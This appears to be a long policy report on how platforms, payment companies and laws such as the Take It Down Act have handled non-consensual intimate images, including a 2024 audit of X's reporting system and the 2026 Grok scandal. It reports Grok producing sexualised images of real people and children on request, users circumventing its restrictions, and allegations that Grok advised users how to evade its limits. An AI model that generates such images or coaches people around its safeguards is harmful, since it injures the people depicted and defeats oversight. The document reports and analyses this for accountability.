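The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had warned of this in December 2020. Without defending Pornhub, it argued that Visa and Mastercard lack the expertise to judge online speech, that nobody elected them to do it, and that some of their rules would probably be unconstitutional if a US government adopted them. Most websites need at least one of the two companies, so an arbitrary policy at either can become a rule for the whole internet.

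The EFF also noted that such decisions had hurt others before, including WikiLeaks, the independent book publisher Smashwords and many individual sex workers. Some of Pornhub's strongest critics were sex workers who had lost access to card payments. In the EFF's view, the card companies had helped Pornhub dominate its market by cutting off smaller competitors.

Campaigners and victims answer that a card company is already involved if it keeps processing the payments. Fleites's lawyers contend that Visa excused MindGeek from its normal standards because MindGeek brought it so many transactions. Her case also shows what could happen when a victim had to wait for the website to act. According to her complaint, MindGeek took about two weeks to remove the first video after she reported it, and one of the copies users later uploaded reached 2.7 million views. When she reported such copies, the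 company asked her for photographs to prove that she was the child in them.

Judge Carney took a similar view when Visa warned that the lawsuit would "upend the financial and payment industries". He replied that nobody was asking Visa to check billions of transactions, only to stop serving a large, well-known business that, according to the complaint, it knew was making money from child abuse.

Carney's standard is a better answer to the EFF for Pornhub than for Steam. It is met only when the material is illegal and the payment company knows about it, so lawful games would not meet it. Visa and Mastercard claim much the same standard, since both say they let lawmakers decide what people may buy. But their brand rules, and the banks that apply them, are more restrictive.

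The EFF proposes a more varied payments market, in which no two companies could decide what a website may publish. That would protect itch.io and the sex workers who lost their accounts. It would also have given Pornhub other ways to take payments in December 2020, and less reason to remove 10 million videos.

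## Whether the bans were enforced: a field experiment and the later record

In 2015, Twitter banned intimate pictures posted without consent. The ban was still in its rules in 2024, when a team led by researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether the company, now called X, enforced it. They reported 25 nude images under that rule, and X removed none of them in three weeks. They also reported 25 copies of the same images as copyright infringement, and X removed all of those within 25 hours.

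### How the experiment worked

Qiwei and colleagues used an AI image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They then reported each post separately, citing copyright infringement for the posts from five accounts and non-consensual nudity for the posts from the other five.

The researchers made the accounts as alike as possible. None had a profile photo or a biography, and each followed 10 to 15 popular accounts about cooking, sport, photography or pets. They sent the reports from five further accounts, one for each invented woman. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me" and the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo". Both said the sender had not consented to the picture and asked X to remove it immediately. The copyright reports also contained some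 legal text, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version.

The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting any of the 50 pictures, in case X found them by itself. It apparently did not, since they went on to report them all.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Time between posting and reporting | 17 to 19 days | 10 to 12 days |
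| Images removed within 21 days of the report | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

All the copies of one woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other, so X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches. The 25 removals may represent only about five separate decisions. Even then, the probability of getting five removals out of five against none out of five by chance would be below 1%.

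X also failed to apply its own penalty. Its rule is to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posts a non-consensual picture, but the five accounts reported for nudity did not even receive a notification.

Posting nude deepfakes to study them carries risks. The researchers checked every face with facial recognition software and reverse image searches, and used only pictures that matched no real person. They did nothing to promote the posts, which averaged about eight views each. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. The university's review board classified the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, which the researchers took as a sign that such boards offer limited ethical guidance. The researchers also sent X 25 copyright notices in the names of invented people, and judged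 that these would hardly burden a company that receives over 150,000 a year.

### What the difference between the reports shows

The pictures and accounts were practically the same in both groups, so the type of report almost certainly caused the difference in outcome. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead author's conclusion: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." If X ignores a valid copyright notice, it can lose its protection against a claim for damages. In 2024 it risked no comparable penalty for ignoring a report under its own rule.

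The experiment supports the first half of that sentence better than the second, because the two kinds of report differed in more than the penalty behind them. X's nudity form required official identification, unlike its copyright form. X may have found it harder to verify the identity of a woman who does not exist, but it did not write back to ask for better proof, as it had when a copyright notice was too short. X also had long experience with copyright notices and probably had staff assigned to them. But companies build such systems mainly because of the law, so this difference is also partly a result of the legal penalty.

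The test covered one platform, X, for about four weeks. All five invented women were white and appeared to be between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Hardly anyone saw the posts, and X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading widely. The results also don't show how other companies treated such reports. Microsoft, for example, reported acting on most of the requests it received in late 2015.

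Copyright law is a poor substitute for an enforced ban, even for a victim who took the picture herself. Qiwei and colleagues note that a copyright complaint must include the sender's full name and street address, and that X passes these on to the person who posted the picture. A woman who complained about a picture posted by a stalker would therefore be giving him her address. In the experiment, X emailed the whole complaint to the suspended accounts.

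### Twitter after the 2022 sale

According to Qiwei and colleagues, Twitter's priorities shifted towards free speech after Elon Musk took over in October 2022, and the company tolerated a wider range of content, some of it potentially harmful. In January 2024 X announced that users could share adult nudity if everyone involved had consented to its production and distribution. A moderator usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented to its being made or shared.

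Musk's company kept the written ban on non-consensual nudity, which Twitter had last updated in December 2021. The sale is an obvious possible reason the ban was not enforced, but without a similar test from before 2022 we cannot tell how much enforcement changed.

X kept its rule against revenge porn but ignored the reports. That is closer to Linda Griffin's prediction that companies will neglect their own promises than to David Evan Harris's account of companies abandoning restraint to compete, because it is hard to see how X would have gained customers by announcing that it allowed revenge porn.

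### What Reddit's bans achieved

Reddit's closures of whole forums show that a platform can enforce a ban when it makes the effort. Most of the research is on hateful communities, because their members leave long public comment histories that researchers can compare before and after a ban.

In 2015 Reddit closed r/FatPeopleHate, whose members mocked overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) recounts that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many members then left Reddit and those who stayed used much less hate speech. When Reddit took the milder step of putting forums behind a warning, the forums attracted far fewer new members, but existing members behaved much as before.

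The bans lasted because Reddit continued to enforce them. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) describes how members of r/FatPeopleHate opened replacement forums and Reddit banned many of those too. Some members moved into existing forums about weight, where other users and moderators worked to contain them. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) concludes from this early research that the bans "worked for Reddit".

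The results varied more when Reddit later closed many forums at once. *The Great Ban* (2024) cites a study of the 15 most popular of these forums, in which the most active users cut back the most, but reactions differed between forums and even between members of the same forum.

Some of the banned communities rebuilt elsewhere. After Reddit closed r/incels in November 2017, two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that users who left for their own website after the ban on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, posted less there but became more toxic. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares r/FatPeopleHate with r/GreatAwakening, a conspiracy forum, after members of both moved to Voat, a rival site. Both communities shrank, but the conspiracy group rebuilt more of its old social network, largely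 through a small number of dedicated members.

A hate forum that loses most of its audience probably does less damage, even if the remaining members become more extreme. The gain is less certain with intimate pictures, because a woman may suffer just as much from a picture on another website, especially if a search for her name still finds it.

### Deepfake pornography since 2018

MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfake videos, opened in 2018, the year Reddit closed r/deepfakes, according to The Independent's *Massive deepfake AI porn site shutting down for good*. By November 2023 it had 43,000 of these videos, depicting 3,800 people, and users had watched them more than 1.5 billion times, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

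MrDeepFakes also enforced its own content rules badly. It supposedly banned videos of private individuals, but the researchers documented hundreds of cases. They also found more than 1,000 videos with violent scenes of rape and abuse.

Estimates for the whole internet are rougher. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites an industry count by Home Security Heroes of 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, a 550% increase since 2019, which implies about 14,700 in 2019. The count covers deepfakes of every kind, but about 98% of deepfake content online is pornographic, according to Qiwei and colleagues. The count also misses much of the problem, because many people now make still images with apps and share them privately. According to news reports cited in *Behind the Deepfake*, people have used tools on the messaging service Telegram to make fake nude images of more than 680,000 women.

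The platforms' bans did not stop the material from spreading elsewhere, but this growth does not prove that they were useless. The software became much easier to use over the same years, and there might have been even more deepfakes if Reddit and Pornhub had continued to allow them.

MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, seven years after Reddit's ban. A notice on its homepage said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that the resulting data loss made it impossible to continue. It did not name the provider or give the provider's reasons. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act the week before, which may have worried the provider, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Like Pornhub, MrDeepFakes changed course when it lost a supplier. The closure probably did not reduce the total amount of deepfake pornography for long, since a February 2026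 study concludes in its title that *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress had failed to pass several earlier bills on intimate images, including one in 2023 and one in 2024. Senator Cory Booker held up the Take It Down Act in mid-2024 because he considered its language vague and its criminal penalties too broad. He agreed to a slightly revised version after criticism from victims' families, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House followed in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

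The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person, including deepfakes, without their consent. This part took effect immediately. The Act also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images on request, but gave them until 19 May 2026 to prepare.

Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that a valid request must contain:

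1. the signature of the person in the picture or someone authorised to act for them;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a short statement that the sender believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual;
4. contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove identical copies. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. The Act applies no matter who took the picture, so it helps the victims whom copyright law leaves out. The duty to look for copies could also make a practical difference, because in the Michigan researchers' trial runs X removed only the reported post and left up an identical picture, even when the same account had posted both.

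Fast removal matters because a typical post gets most of its attention in the first day or so. A platform that uses the full 48 hours will often remove a picture after most of its viewers have already seen it.

Several large platforms supported the bill, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Meta said it had been complying for several months before the deadline. The theory of free riding would predict this support, because a company that already pays to enforce a ban loses little from a law, and the law makes its competitors pay too.

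### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC and the Justice Department enforce different parts of the Act. The account below draws on their announcements, Orrick, and *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| April | James Strahler pleads guilty to publishing AI-generated sexual images, the first conviction | Criminal |
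| 11 May | The FTC reminds 15 large companies of the coming deadline, including Meta, Reddit and X | Platform duty |
| 19 May | The removal duty takes effect and the FTC opens a website for complaints | Platform duty |
| 20 May | The FTC sends warning letters to 12 companies | Platform duty |
| June | Federal authorities seize the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com | Criminal |

The 12 companies offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. In letters to the companies, the FTC said they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. It demanded immediate compliance but noted that the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law.

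The two seized domains had published hundreds of thousands of deepfakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police alerted the Americans to the site, and the Americans shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. This was a serious operation, but its target was a site that existed to publish deepfakes, so it is little evidence of how the government will treat a large platform that is slow to answer complaints.

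As of the end of October 2026, the FTC had apparently not sued any platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. In September it was still collecting evidence, and asked victims to come forward in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October it announced an information event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

The closest thing to a repeat of the Michigan audit is a check by Indicator, a publication about online deception, between 12 and 19 May. Its reporters reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times. By the deadline, they had found some way to report deepfake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that mentions the Take It Down Act. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. A student at Cornell Tech found that ads for paid removal services could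 push the official forms down in search results.

Indicator tested whether the forms existed, not whether the companies acted on them. X already had a form in 2024. Repeating the original experiment now would need only a few days and would show whether a legal penalty improves removal under the nudity procedure too.

### The free-speech objections

The EFF opposed the bill while Congress was debating it. It argued that the removal duty covers a wider range of sexual images than the criminal part of the Act, and that platforms with 48 hours to decide will delete lawful material without checking. It also feared that encrypted messaging services, which cannot see what their users send, might have to weaken their encryption to comply. The Authors Guild, the Freedom of the Press Foundation and other groups joined the EFF in a letter of protest to the Senate.

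False complaints are a particular worry because the Act has fewer safeguards against them than copyright law does. It has no counter-notice for the person who posted the picture and no liability for fraudulent requests. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have left out the counter-notice deliberately, to spare victims further harm, but predicts that people will exploit the omission.

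The Michigan experiment lends this fear some support, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. X deleted 25 pictures and suspended five accounts in response to copyright notices from people who did not exist, even though copyright law punishes false notices. A platform that faces a penalty for leaving material up, and none for wrongly removing it, has little reason to check whether a notice is genuine.

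Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the likely result is "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about complaints against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would "use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects the government to be lenient with companies close to it, particularly X. The FTC sent its first warnings to nudify sites rather than large platforms, but those sites apparently had no removal process at all, so the choice is not good evidence of favouritism.

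The EFF proposed instead enforcing existing laws against the people who share the pictures and letting platforms improve their own reporting systems. The X audit makes the second part hard to accept, because X had a reporting system and did not act on the reports. Prosecuting the person who posted a picture also does not remove it. The EFF's request for protection against false complaints is more convincing, and Congress could add that protection without giving up the deadline.

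The law may also prove weaker than both sides expect. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, argued that the law's ambiguous wording gives companies wide latitude, and Orrick agrees that nobody yet knows what counts as a reasonable effort to find copies. As the audit's lead author told Hindi, victims must still search for the pictures themselves and start again whenever one reappears on another site.

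On the day the removal duty took effect, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include Take It Down requests in their transparency reports. To settle the argument, outsiders would need to know how quickly each platform acted, how many requests it refused, and how many of the pictures it removed were lawful, as well as the number of requests.

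## Grok in 2026: a frontier developer under the same pressures

Grok is an AI chatbot available through its own app and website and on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, trains frontier models in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk controls X and xAI through SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which has renamed the developer "SpaceX Super Intelligence", according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*. Around the start of 2026, Grok made sexual pictures of real people on request, and X published them. Musk's companies faced much the same choice as Reddit and Twitter in 2018, but their own product had made the material.

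### From late December to 14 January

Grok already had a "spicy mode" for sexual content in 2025. Gizmodo tested it that August and found it easier to get pictures of undressed women than of undressed men, as Novak (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*. In December xAI opened image generation and editing to all users, according to the Virginia lawsuit quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). X users soon began using Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and girls, and some of the pictures showed children.

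The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X within days, including 23,000 of children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "pornographic", and an estimate from a campaign group calls for some caution. But even a tenth of the estimated total would be several times the 43,000 videos that the deepfake site MrDeepFakes collected in five years.

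Musk first treated the trend as a joke. When Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini, he replied "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode of Techdirt. He also praised X's user growth during the same period, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. As more journalists reported that the pictures included children, he warned that people who used Grok this way would suffer consequences. X's safety account issued a similar warning at the start of January, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). These warnings addressed users and did not change the feature.

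The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. The company first limited image generation and editing that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It restricted the tools on X to paying users. This removed most potential users and tied the rest to a payment record, but it also meant X was selling a heavily criticized feature.

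On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Two days later X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this limit applied in every country and included paying users. X also promised to delete posts showing child sexual abuse or non-consensual nudity.

X's limit on generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear was narrower than its editing limit. The Express Tribune reports that X blocked generation only in places where such pictures were illegal. The editing limit was voluntary in many countries because it went further than their laws required. When it came to generation, X did only what each country's law required, which suggests that legal risk mattered a great deal to the company.

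### What the press, users and governments achieved

For more than a week, Musk and his company responded to press reports about the pictures with warnings to users. The company limited the tools only in the week when Ofcom set its deadline. Governments were also objecting at the time, so the change can't be attributed to Ofcom alone. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and further countries opened or widened investigations. British ministers threatened X with fines or a ban, and Musk replied, "They just want to suppress free speech." California's attorney general began an investigation of xAI shortly before the announcement of 14 January.

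Users pushed in both directions. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her. But many others wanted the feature, and The Record reports that Grok's user base "exploded overnight" in December. For the first few weeks the scandal seems to have attracted customers, whereas a simple model of self-restraint assumes that scandals drive them away. That would have made restraint harder to justify commercially.

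### Why the app stores kept X and Grok

Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google asking them to remove X from their app stores. They argued that X's production of non-consensual sexual images broke the stores' terms of service. Both companies had removed small "nudify" apps, but they kept X and Grok.

Apple and Google most likely left X in their stores because removing it would have had larger consequences than removing a nudify app. A nudify app has a single purpose, and a store loses almost nothing by deleting it. Removing X would have taken a general news and messaging service away from millions of people, most of whom had never made a nudified picture, and would have started a dispute with one of the world's richest men. X's restrictions of 14 January also gave the stores a reason to wait. Apple and Google may have pressed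 X in private, which a public chronology would not show.

If the senators read the terms correctly, the stores enforced a rule against minor offenders but not against a major one. Card companies did something similar in 2020, when they stopped serving Pornhub but continued serving Facebook. A supplier's threat to withdraw is most effective against customers whose business it doesn't need.

In December 2026, the European Commission was asking Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to limit the spread of tools for sexual deepfakes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

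### Payment companies, advertisers and Ofcom's power over them

Card companies transformed Pornhub and Civitai but played no visible part in the Grok case. DW and The Express Tribune link the January restrictions to public backlash and government action, not to payment firms or advertisers. Yet X had just made its image tools a benefit for paying subscribers, so card payments were helping to fund them.

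X was also less exposed to pressure from card networks than Pornhub. It belongs to a group with large businesses in rockets and satellites, and the image tools were a small part of what its subscribers paid for. Visa and Mastercard could hardly have blocked payments for the images alone, so they would have had to cut off the whole subscription service, or threaten to.

British courts can impose this kind of pressure when suppliers don't act by themselves. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures" (Ofcom, 2026). The court may order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or order internet providers to block it in the UK. The order must be proportionate and prevent significant harm to people there.

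This is much slower than a card company's own decision. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October 2026 that Ofcom can begin the court process only while a service is still breaking its duties (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He said an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. A company that breaks the law for months can therefore avoid an order by fixing the fault, or by blocking British users, before Ofcom reaches court.

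Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek court orders in advance, and on reasonable suspicion in urgent cases. Because that process would still depend on a court, he also raised the idea of giving Ofcom the power to demand temporary action directly.

Fines have had limited effect so far. Ofcom has imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers have paid, for a combined £135,000. Most of the 11 providers are small foreign services that are hard to pursue. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, and they usually have British assets that courts can seize. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

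### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions had gaps from the first day. On the evening of 14 January, reporters using a free account on the separate Grok app could still generate revealing pictures of a person, according to a report carried by techyes. On X, Grok had begun to refuse some common requests the day before. Musk blamed the remaining problems on user requests and "adversarial hacking". TechSpot and The Washington Times (2026) also mentioned reports that the new block was easy to bypass or not yet working. Tests run within hours of an announcement may take place before engineers finish rolling out the change, so later checks are better evidence.

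*WIRED* carried out such a check in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of celebrities and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Guides to getting around the limits were publicly available. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that some of the pictures and videos were stylised and others looked like photographs. After *WIRED* asked about the deepfakes, some became unavailable and X deleted several posts. Reddit also tended to act on the forums that journalists had found.

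Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised pictures of people after users said the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner took the preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal law by failing to build in safeguards from the start, and had not yet seen evidence that the new safeguards worked.

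Complaints from Grok users, however, provide some evidence that the limits had an effect. Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain complaints about Grok sent to the Federal Trade Commission. In one, a Minnesota user said Grok now blocked a type of video "100% of the time," although it had previously made such videos from the same picture and instructions. Gizmodo also found many similar complaints on Reddit's Grok forum.

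The restrictions therefore seem to have stopped many ordinary requests while still allowing determined users to get around them. The dozens of deepfakes found in June show that some got through, but not how many. Repeating the January estimate with the same method would show how far the volume had fallen.

### The companies' defence and the lawsuits

xAI maintains that responsibility lies with the people who misuse Grok. In July it sued a user from South Carolina in a federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. Police had arrested him in February. In its complaint xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and cited its ban on undressing real people. It has also challenged Minnesota's law in court.

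In its complaint, the company also said it had sent 73,604 reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. But the center has said that more than 90% of xAI's referrals were unusable because they lacked essential information, according to Harrison Dupré. The arrests are better evidence of enforcement than the number of reports, though they come after the harm.

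Several people have sued the company, including three teenagers in Tennessee. In July, the British Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. Both attorneys general are Democrats, and both rely on state consumer protection law. They make three main allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

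- **A deliberate choice.** Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits", removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and marketed a mode built to produce nudity.
- **False reassurance.** The companies told the public that they had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and had tools to prevent such images. The states contend that this was untrue.
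- **A continuing problem.** Grok can allegedly still make non-consensual sexual images, and even advises users on how to get around its limits.

The second allegation could matter well beyond this case, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may break consumer law even if it promised the safeguard voluntarily. The states are also seeking civil penalties, court orders to stop the practices, and the return of illegal profits. If they succeed, xAI would lose some of what it earned by being permissive.

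SpaceX responded to the two states in a statement on X. It wrote that "protecting children is non-negotiable" and that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to defeat its safeguards. It said it had "acted promptly" to strengthen protections designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people.

The defence is reasonable where users went to great lengths to deceive the system. It is less convincing for December, when the practice was so widespread and open that Musk joined in with a picture of himself. If the estimate of 3 million images is roughly right, there were too many for a few skilled offenders to have made.

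In May, before its stock-market listing, SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims. Clubic links the whole sum to Grok, but InternetUA reports that it covers various pending claims, some of which concern Grok. SpaceX had therefore reserved at most $530 million for this scandal.

### The open cases in Britain and the EU

By mid-October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence on X and was deciding whether the company had breached its duties. It had found that some users could reach pornography without proving their age, but X then changed its systems. Ofcom therefore narrowed the case to how X handles illegal content and complaints. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision.

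X was more cooperative over terrorism and hate speech. Its first quarterly report to Ofcom on how it handles such material showed that it had met agreed targets for reviewing users' reports faster, although Ofcom still had concerns about illegal posts.

The European Commission has not decided its case either. It is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely connected with it, so X had no right to leave it out.

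Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. If that is right, the company lacked the staff to enforce its rules, whatever its intentions.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities. Bikini pictures, which X's January limits addressed, may often fall outside the ban.

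Enforcement of the ban is uncertain. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned, days before the ban took effect, that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. One advantage of the new ban is that it applies to the AI system itself, so regulators would not have to prove that a chatbot belongs to a very large platform.

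### Comparison with 2018

The table counts X's response time from four dates:

| Starting point | Time until the restrictions of 14 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gizmodo's test of "spicy mode", August 2025 | About five months |
| The first wave of edited pictures, late December 2025 | Two to three weeks |
| Ofcom's first contact, 5 January | Nine days |
| Ofcom's formal investigation, 12 January | Two days |

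Measured from late December, the fairest starting point for the editing feature, X acted faster than Reddit did in 2018, which took about two months, but much more slowly than the companies that banned deepfakes within hours. Delay also did more damage in 2026, because Grok could produce an enormous number of pictures while its owner decided what to do, whereas Reddit's users had to make each video themselves with early software.

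X also had more to give up than Reddit, because it had to restrict a new feature that was attracting users to a product the Virginia lawsuit calls "lagging".

Politics is one possible explanation for X's reluctance. The US administration has pressed European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, and the senators and attorneys general who challenged Musk's companies over Grok were Democrats. Politics may help explain why no large penalty has followed, but it explains less about the company's first response. ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers are under the same American government, both blocked such requests immediately, according to InternetUA.

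That contrast points to decisions inside Musk's companies. Twitter acted within a day in 2018 under earlier management, but under Musk, X ignored the nudity reports in the 2024 experiment. Because Musk controlled the company, his amusement at the pictures could also set its tone in the first days.

The evidence for a profit motive is harder to judge because much of it comes from opponents in court. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. But Musk has publicly praised the growth in users, and X's decision to reserve the image tools for subscribers is also public. Musk has also said that Grok may allow as much nudity as an R-rated film, so permissiveness was part of what the company sold.

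David Evan Harris's argument about competition only partly fits Grok. A developer behind its rivals seems to have offered what they refused to, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not relax their filters to win users back.

Musk's control and the pursuit of profit are hard to separate, because he chose the strategy that made the feature valuable. New management with the same business model would help distinguish them. If X escaped a penalty in the British and European cases and then loosened its limits, that would suggest that fear of the law had kept those limits in place.

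## Other quick restrictions that AI companies imposed on themselves

Musk's companies resisted limits on Grok for weeks, but between October 2025 and October 2026 three other AI companies restricted their products or research without an order from a court or regulator. OpenAI stopped its video app from imitating Martin Luther King Jr. The chatbot service Character.AI barred minors from its main feature. Anthropic withheld a model that was unusually good at hacking, and later cut its internal tests off from the internet.

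### Likenesses in OpenAI's Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, an app that makes realistic videos from written descriptions, on 30 September 2025. It reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Users soon made videos of dead public figures such as Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. King's daughter Bernice objected that they showed her father in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, as Gutierrez (2025) reported.

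On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. OpenAI also promised stricter limits on depicting historical figures, and let the representatives of other dead people opt out. In the statement, which CP24 (2025) quotes, the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in doing so but concluded that families should have the final say.

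The opt-out relied heavily on those families to come forward. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, notes that OpenAI still allowed videos of dead celebrities and says much of the damage to King's image had already been done. Google's 2015 policy on revenge porn had a similar weakness, because it helped only people who knew about the pictures and asked Google to act.

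A sceptic can read the pause as legal caution. In a 1982 case over plastic busts of King, Georgia's highest court ruled that the right to control the commercial use of a person's likeness survives death. His estate therefore posed a greater legal threat than most families would, and OpenAI acknowledged that it acted after the estate complained.

The pause can't have been much of a sacrifice for OpenAI, since it blocked depictions of only one man and the app could still depict many others. It also left existing clips in circulation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) mentions a fake video, posted beneath OpenAI's announcement, in which King swears. By calling the measure a pause, OpenAI kept the option of allowing such videos again.

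### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI is a consumer service where people talk to invented characters or create their own. It is not a frontier developer, but its case is useful because the restriction affected its main feature.

In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI over his suicide. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had died that February after becoming deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots. Character.AI introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day the family sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families sued over the following year.

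On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited minors to two hours a day. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

Character.AI made a change on the day of the first lawsuit, but closed the feature at the centre of the suit only about a year later, 20 months after Setzer's death.

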